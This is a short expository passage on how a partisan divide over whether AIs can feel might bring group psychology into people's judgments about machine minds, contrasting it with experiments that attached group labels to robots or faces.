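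A partisan split over whether AIs can feel would also bring group psychology into mind attribution, but in a different way from the experiments. The experiments attached the group label to the robot or the face, whereas a partisan dispute would attach it to the belief. People might say that AIs can feel, or that they can't, because their own side says so, even about a machine with no nationality, team or colour.
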